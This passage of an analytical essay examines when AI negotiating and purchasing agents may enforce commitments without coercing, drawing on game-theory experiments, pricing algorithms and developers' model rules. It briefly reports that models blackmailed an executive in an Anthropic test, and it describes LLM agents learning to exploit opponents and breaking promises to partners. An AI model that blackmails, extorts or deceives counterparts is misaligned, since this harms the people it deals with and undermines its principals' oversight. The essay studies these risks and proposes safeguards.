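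The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but the students cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. The two extortionate programs therefore earned 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, while the generous ones earned 23.5 and 23.7. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

This game had no separate option to punish, but refusing to cooperate had the same effect. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness probably explains much of this resistance. The students may also have needed more time to learn what paid best, but the generous programs were just as complicated and students learned to cooperate with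 them.

Later experiments show that this resistance has limits. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. People may see no point in resenting a program that can't be shamed into changing. This is worrying for AI agents, because their counterparts will often know they are dealing with an AI.

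Power also affects whether players extort their partners. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one player could replace another. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power extorted their partners, and they earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The extorted partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A purchasing agent that can easily switch suppliers has a similar advantage. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion led cooperation to break down.

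Language models can learn to exploit an opponent through moves alone. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small models on repeated games. When both models simply learned to raise their own scores in the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to defect. The study then gave one model a running count of past outcomes and updated it only after its opponent had been through five rounds of learning. This model learned to steer its opponent into exploitable play. Updating more slowly works like a commitment, because the faster learner adapts to the slower one. In games that reward coordination, the same method made both models better off.

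### Pricing algorithms that punish

Some sellers already use software that reacts to competitors' prices far faster than the competitors can respond. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a seller of this kind and a slower rival that cares only about its current profit. In their main numerical example, production is free and each firm sells

1 − 0.75 × (own price) + 0.5 × (other firm's price).

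The table compares ordinary competition and collusion with a case in which the fast firm reacts instantly and is fully committed to its pricing rule.

| | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| They collude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast firm uses its algorithm | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

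The fast firm's algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to whatever price is most profitable for the fast firm. A rival that cut its price to 1.31 would earn 1.29 if the fast firm stayed at 1.93, but the algorithm drops to 1.10, so the rival earns only 0.75. The rival earns slightly more by keeping its price at 2.15.

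This punishment is profitable for the fast firm, so in Schelling's terms it is a warning. The firm needs commitment to make credible its promise to spare a rival that complies. With the rival at 2.15, the fast firm could cut its price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 until the rival responded. A rival that expected this would not raise its price. Because the firm rarely reprograms its algorithm, the rival can count on the high price lasting.

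Brown and MacKay call the result coercive, but it would not count as coercion under most of the tests above. The rival earns slightly more than it would under ordinary competition, and every seller has a right to lower its prices. Customers lose, and they can be worse off than if the two firms had colluded. Tests that cover only the threatener and its target leave out this harm. Antitrust law may not address it either. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that the law cannot solve the problem when firms raise prices without colluding.

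The rival doesn't need to know about the algorithm. In another version of the model, the rival adjusts its price a little at a time in whichever direction raises its profit. The fast firm follows a simpler rule, lowering its own price in proportion whenever the rival lowers its price. If the fast firm reacts instantly, the rival's price settles at 1.73, and simulations by Brown and MacKay show that this kind of learning converges quickly. Nobody has communicated a claim to the rival, so this isn't coercion on Nozick's account, and "manipulation" may be a better word for it.

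Algorithms can also learn to punish without being programmed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had learning algorithms compete repeatedly on price. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others temporarily cut theirs, then gradually returned to the high price. This arrangement harms customers, yet it would pass the test of accepting one's own rule, because each algorithm faced the same rule it applied to the others. The result depends on how the algorithms learn. According to Brown and MacKay, Asker and colleagues later showed that some algorithms of the same general type reach competitive prices.

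Evidence from petrol stations suggests that pricing software can raise prices. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Assad and colleagues in which German stations that adopted pricing algorithms changed prices more often and charged more. Byrne and colleagues studied a market in which a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing and reacting to its rivals' prices, and found that differences in how often firms change prices push prices up.

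### Assistants that commit first

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, raises a similar concern about ordinary life. Two people, Rita and Robert, let their AI assistants choose a restaurant. Rita's assistant could book her favourite a fraction of a second before Robert's acts, then insist that the matter is settled. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the assistants that get the best results for their users will be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*", and that companies may compete to build them. Robert may experience the booking as coercion because it leaves him fewer options, unless he bypasses the assistants and talks to Rita.

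On most of the accounts above, narrowing someone's options isn't enough to coerce them. Someone who buys the last concert ticket narrows other people's options without threatening them. Rita's assistant has not announced a penalty, and Robert has no right to a particular restaurant. The concern is stronger when the situation repeats. Suppose that dinner together is worth 3 to whoever gets their favourite restaurant and 2 to the other, and that eating alone is worth nothing. If they took turns choosing, each would average 2.5. If Rita's assistant always books first, she gets 3 every time and Robert gets 2. Accepting is still his best choice each time, since he would otherwise eat alone, but over a hundred dinners he gets 50 less than he would if they took turns.

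Some political philosophers, including Philip Pettit, would call Robert's problem domination, which means living under someone else's power to impose their will on one's choices. Gabriel and colleagues add that the pattern may erode Robert's trust in Rita without either of them realizing an assistant caused it. They think this matters little for friends choosing a restaurant, but much more if Rita and Robert are elected representatives whose assistants are dividing public money between education and social care.

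## What rules could let an agent enforce commitments without coercing?

A company can limit what its purchasing agent may threaten without first having a complete theory of coercion. It can set rules for who approves a threat, how much harm the agent may do, and when someone has to check the facts. Each rule prevents some wrongful or excessive punishment, but most also give a supplier slightly more reason to think it can deliver late without being punished.

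### Who may threaten, and with what

The company can let the agent make only threats that a named person has approved in advance. This stops the agent from inventing its own, as models did when they blackmailed the executive in Anthropic's test. But suppliers will find conduct the approved threats don't cover. A supplier facing a penalty for lateness might send poor goods on time, and the agent would have no response until somebody approved one. The company also has to decide who may drop a threat. If the agent can, suppliers will plead with it. The agent will bargain more firmly if only the head of purchasing can, for the reason Schelling gave when he discussed delegation.

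The company can also restrict the agent to withdrawing cooperation. The agent could then pause orders, cancel a contract or refuse future business, but it could not spread false complaints or attack a supplier's computers. A supplier punished by mistake would lose at most the value of the relationship. Withdrawing cooperation can be enough to protect the agent's principal. In the catering experiment by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, a reference program kept each contract until its partner broke it, then stopped dealing with that partner. As a supplier, it lost nothing to customers who never paid. When one such program supplied another, the supplier broke the contract in only 2.8% of games, presumably because of spoiled or lost goods.

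The threat of withdrawal deters a supplier only if it has enough future income to lose. Suppose that delivering late saves the supplier $2,000, that the buyer can prove lateness half the time, and that the contract earns the supplier $500 a month. The supplier's expected loss from cancellation then exceeds the saving only if more than eight months of the contract remain. Near the end, the buyer needs another deterrent, such as a deposit. Withdrawal can also ruin a supplier that has only one customer, so it isn't always a mild penalty.

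### Limits on how the agent punishes

A cap limits the damage from any single punishment, including a mistaken one. If the agent can take at most *K* and can prove a breach with probability *p*, it deters only breaches that gain the supplier less than *p* × *K*. With a cap of $3,000 and a 50% chance of proof, that limit is $1,500, so the supplier that saves $2,000 will still deliver late. Better records can make up for the cap by making proof more likely. At a 70% chance, the limit rises to $2,100, which is more than the supplier saves.

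The company could also cap the number of punishments at, say, three canceled contracts a day, so that a faulty clock cannot cause the agent to cancel every contract at once. But if twenty suppliers are late, each has only a 15% chance of losing its contract, so suppliers who hear that others are running late will worry less about being late themselves.

Proportionality means that worse breaches bring heavier punishments. It protects suppliers from losing an entire order over a minor breach, and it can also deter them from making a breach worse. If the agent cancels the order whether delivery is an hour late or a week late, a supplier that is already late has no reason to hurry. The weakness of proportionality is that a supplier may treat a small fee as the price of extra time.

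Notice and a chance to explain protect suppliers against errors in the record. The agent might announce a cancellation 48 hours ahead and ask for evidence that the goods arrived on time, but a dishonest supplier can use that time to invent a story or move its money out of reach. Excuses are a bigger problem, because a supplier that expects them to be accepted has less to fear. The company can limit this by letting the supplier dispute whether the delivery was late but not whether the lateness was excusable. That keeps most of the deterrence, though it also means punishing a supplier whose lorry was delayed by a storm.

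Reversible punishments make mistakes easier to correct. Pausing orders is simpler to undo than cancelling a contract, and a third party can return a deposit it has only frozen. But a supplier that expects the company to reverse half of its punishments will treat each one as half as severe. The agent preserves more deterrence if it reverses a punishment only when there is proof of an error.

An expiry date stops an agent from enforcing a threat that no longer serves its purpose. Without one, the agent might keep enforcing a deadline after the company has changed its plans or the person who approved the threat has left. Because the target can wait for a threat to expire, the date should fall after breaking the rule has stopped being worthwhile. Punishments can expire too. A supplier has a reason to start delivering on time if it knows orders will resume in three months, but not if it has lost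 the business for good.

Finally, the company can require a person to approve anything severe or irreversible. The reviewer might notice that every delivery in the city was late that day, or that the record makes no sense. Review slows punishment, and the threat stops working if the reviewer excuses too many late suppliers. Review also adds little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the agent recommends, which becomes more likely when there are hundreds of cases a day. A company could therefore let the agent charge late fees by itself and have the reviewer check only cancellations.

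### Forgiving mistakes

Agents will sometimes break a commitment by accident, and the damage depends on how both sides retaliate. For example, two agents, A and B, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Press and Dyson used. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, but a software fault makes A defect once. The table compares them with a contrite pair, in which a player who defected without provocation accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn.

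| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pair: A | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Strict pair: B | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Contrite pair: A | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Contrite pair: B | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The strict players keep punishing each other's punishments and average 2.5 points a round. A second mistake can restore cooperation, but it can just as easily leave them both defecting. If mistakes keep happening, the pair spends only a quarter of a long game in mutual cooperation, and each player averages 2.25. Rarer mistakes don't improve this average, because the pair also takes longer to return to cooperation.

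A generous player forgives some defections at random. If both players forgive one defection in three, a mistaken defection leads on average to two retaliations before cooperation resumes, and the pair loses 3 points in all. But generosity also weakens the deterrent against cheating. A partner that defects once on purpose gains 2 points and then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 to retaliation, so on average it breaks even. If players forgave more often than that, a partner could gain by cheating occasionally.

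The contrite pair loses only 2 points, and a deliberate cheat gains 2 and then loses 3 for certain. But a contrite player can repair only its own mistakes. If its partner is a strict retaliator and makes the mistake, the two fall into the same endless exchange as the strict pair.

This helps to explain the results of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which compared such strategies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better among players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) likewise found that the most forgiving strategies generally perform best but are easier to exploit.

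Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice. A purchasing agent may also misread what its partner did, and contrition doesn't repair that kind of mistake. Suppose the goods arrive on time but the buyer's clock marks them late. The buyer retaliates, believing it is justified. The supplier knows it did nothing wrong, so it retaliates in turn. By then the buyer has gone back to cooperating, so it sees this as a new offence. The two keep taking turns to retaliate and average 2.5 points a round, no better than the strict pair. Generosity would still end this quarrel, as would a delivery record that both sides can see or a chance for the supplier to explain before the buyer acts.

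### Renegotiation

A supplier can also try to pay to avoid punishment. After a late delivery, it might offer the purchasing agent a $500 discount in return for keeping a contract that both sides still want. Both gain from the deal, so an agent that is free to renegotiate will accept it. A supplier that foresees this expects a late delivery to cost it only the discount.

Renegotiation can weaken the threat in the deterrence game. Suppose the second player has bound itself to punish every grab, but the players can agree to cancel the punishment and transfer money to each other. After a grab, they have $20 to divide, and they get nothing if they can't agree. If they split it evenly, the first player gets $10, which is more than the $9 from sharing. The commitment still deters a first player who expects to get less than 45% of the $20, so renegotiation weakens the threat most when the target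 is a good bargainer.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed the same problem for players who meet repeatedly, in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a situation where both would prefer another situation in the same equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection fails this test as a punishment, because it gives both players 1 point a round instead of the 3 they were getting before, so both would rather forget the offence and start again. If they can always do that, neither has a reason to fear the punishment.

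A punishment can pass the test if the punisher gains from it. For example, the offender might have to cooperate for a while as the victim defects, which gives the victim 5 points a round and no reason to return early to mutual cooperation, which gives 3. The single retaliation in the contrite pair has this form. But a punisher that gains from punishing may also look for excuses to do it, and suppliers may stop trusting that they will be safe if they comply, much as people shared less with Alam and Rai's paid punishers. A late fee larger than the buyer's loss is both hard to bargain away and tempting to abuse, because the buyer profits from it.

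AI agents may be more sensitive to renegotiation than people are. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. Adapting it raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but doesn't change its value to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller will still do better by accepting. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt the product.

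One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 once it has seen the product. Under the strict form, a buyer that doesn't use the option can never buy. This works like a committed punishment, because losing the sale would hurt both sides. Under the renegotiable form, the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

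| Terms | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Strict option | 90.9% | 100% |

The main agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which played each kind of contract 288 times. Yao and colleagues also asked new buyer agents directly what they would pay for an adapted product, and none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximize profit hardly changed the results. Hoppe and Schmitz think a contract price affects people even when it doesn't bind them, because it shapes what each side feels entitled to. The agents showed no sign of this, although each game was a single encounter and the two experiments differed in other ways. Terms that a partner's agent can renegotiate may therefore give a company no protection.

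### Leaving enforcement to someone else

An outside enforcer can spare the agent from punishing anyone. The buyer proves that the delivery was late, and a court or arbitrator orders the supplier to pay. The buyer doesn't have to give up a profitable contract to punish the supplier, and someone neutral checks the facts. But enforcement takes time and money, and a supplier won't fear a lawsuit that would cost the buyer $5,000 to recover $3,000. Renegotiation also remains a problem, since the parties to a contract can normally agree to change it or settle.

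Software could make it much cheaper to enforce agreements in small disputes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of contracts that language models negotiated for themselves. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 small boards. To enter a red or blue square, a player had to give up a chip of that colour, but one player started with only red chips and the other with only blue. A player that reached the goal earned 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that didn't reach it earned nothing.

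Without a contract, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing bound them to pay. On average, they broke 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a binding contract. One kind listed the squares that each would pay for, and software then transferred the chips automatically. Another kind stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation at every turn to decide whether it covered the move. On the 20 boards where each player needed the other's help, these were the results:

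| Contract | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Enforced by software | 79% |
| Interpreted by a model | 46% |

Across all boards, software enforcement raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares, but both kinds usually left out something the players needed. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, often because they thought the contract was enough. A binding agreement can therefore do harm if the parties overestimate what it covers.

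Enforcement also didn't make the terms fair, and a neutral enforcer would carry out unfair terms just as it would fair ones. On 40 boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, software enforcement raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and didn't significantly change the stronger player's. But a third kind of contract let players share the points they earned by finishing, and on 39% of these unequal boards it gave points to only one side. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

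The models were not the most capable available in 2026, and most played each board only once with each kind of contract. Wyse and colleagues left renegotiation and a proper study of penalties for later work.

### Why courts refuse to enforce some penalties

Under the software contract, a player that couldn't supply a promised chip lost its entire score, however little the failure hurt its partner. Courts in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, are wary of terms like this. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is enough money to put the other side where it would have been if the contract had been kept. The parties can agree on an amount in advance, but the courts won't enforce it if they consider it a penalty.

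English judges long distinguished a genuine estimate of the loss from a sum meant to frighten the other side into performing. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court replaced this with a broader test in two cases, *Cavendish* and *ParkingEye*. A term is now a penalty if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed a free two-hour parking limit by almost an hour. The operator had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers. American courts generally ask whether the amount was reasonable given the expected or actual loss.

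One reason for these limits is that contract law exists to compensate people and leaves punishment to the state. Another is that people signing a contract expect to keep it, so they may agree too easily to harsh terms for breaking it. Economists add that a large penalty can prevent breaches that would leave everyone better off. Suppose a supplier owes goods to a buyer who would lose $3,000 by waiting, and a hospital with an emergency offers the supplier $5,000 extra for the same goods. If the supplier has to cover only the buyer's loss, it can sell to the hospital, compensate the buyer in full and still gain $2,000. With a $10,000 penalty, it will deliver to the buyer, and the hospital will go without unless the parties can renegotiate in time.

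Critics reply that experienced companies may have good reasons to agree on a high penalty. A new supplier might offer one to show that it is reliable. A buyer who can prove only some breaches may also need a penalty larger than the loss from each breach to deter them. A strict comparison with the loss would count against such a clause, but the broader English test could allow it.

A company could give its agent the same limit by capping each punishment according to the interest it protects. For example, the cap could be $4,500 for an hour's delay that stops a production line and $50 for one that doesn't. Leaving this to the courts would be unwise because they usually act after the punishment has been carried out. If a program has already taken the supplier's deposit, the supplier has to sue to get it back.

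### What developers' rules say

AI developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario", without representing that party's interests. It also says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This seems to forbid bluffing, since an agent that threatens to cancel a contract it intends to keep gives the supplier a false impression. The document does let Claude appeal to people's self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant", which would allow a truthful reminder that the contract permits cancellation.

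On Gauthier's later view, a rational agent can't sincerely threaten a punishment that it would then have no reason to carry out. If such an agent also followed the honesty rule, it could give warnings but could not make threats in Schelling's narrow sense unless it had some commitment to follow through. Honesty at the time of the threat also doesn't settle what the agent should do later. It can sincerely intend on Monday to cancel, learn something on Tuesday and change its mind without having lied.

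Anthropic also tells Claude to consider how severe and how reversible a harm would be, and holds unrequested harmful acts to a higher standard than requested ones. These fit the rules above about reversibility and approval. But Anthropic notes on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that the document is written for its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A buyer of a specialized negotiating model would have to check which rules its developer had used.

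OpenAI reorganized its rules in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases them on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to "the circumstances of those affected". These values can conflict for a purchasing agent. The company deploying it may want it to cancel a late supplier's contract, while the supplier's circumstances weigh against cancelling.

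In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A threat to enforce a harsh but valid clause is one such case. General values such as honesty and care don't settle it, so the model has to decide for itself.

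### An agent that never threatens

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by building an agent that never threatens anyone. The agent would keep its own contracts, tell partners truthfully what those contracts and the law provide, and stop dealing with partners that cheat. It would never announce a harm it would rather not inflict.

An agent that makes no threats never has to hide a bluff or carry out a threat that failed. Two such agents can't trap each other with incompatible threats. They are also easier to supervise, because finding threats in an agent's messages is easier than judging whether each one was fair. A developer that is unsure where enforcement becomes coercion can ban threats altogether to avoid borderline cases.

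One objection is that others will exploit an agent that makes no threats. The damage depends on whether they have to deal with it again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that copies its partner's last move loses only the first round to a persistent cheat. In the one-time deterrence game, it gets $1 after a grab, when a successful threat would have brought it $11. The buyers in Yao and colleagues' experiment show how little such an agent can expect from a partner with no reason to be fair. Reputation may not help much either. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so the agents may lack stable reputations. A cheat that returned under a new name each round could take 5 points every time and leave its partner with nothing.

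An agent that never threatens can still punish, however. When second players in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment could not send messages, first players still usually shared in the condition where punishing cost the least, since they had reason to fear unannounced punishment. An agent could keep some of this protection by punishing without warning. But this gives an honest partner no notice of what to avoid, so in that respect it is worse than an open threat. If the agent's published rules also forbid punishment, partners will know they have none to fear.

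The agent can also reduce what a cheat can take. Splitting a $12,000 order into twelve equal deliveries and paying for each on arrival leaves at most $1,000 at risk. Deposits held by a third party and reliable proof of who is behind an agent would also limit losses. These protections make every honest transaction more expensive, and they don't work for goods that can't be split, such as a machine built for one customer. For those, the agent needs a contract that someone else will enforce.
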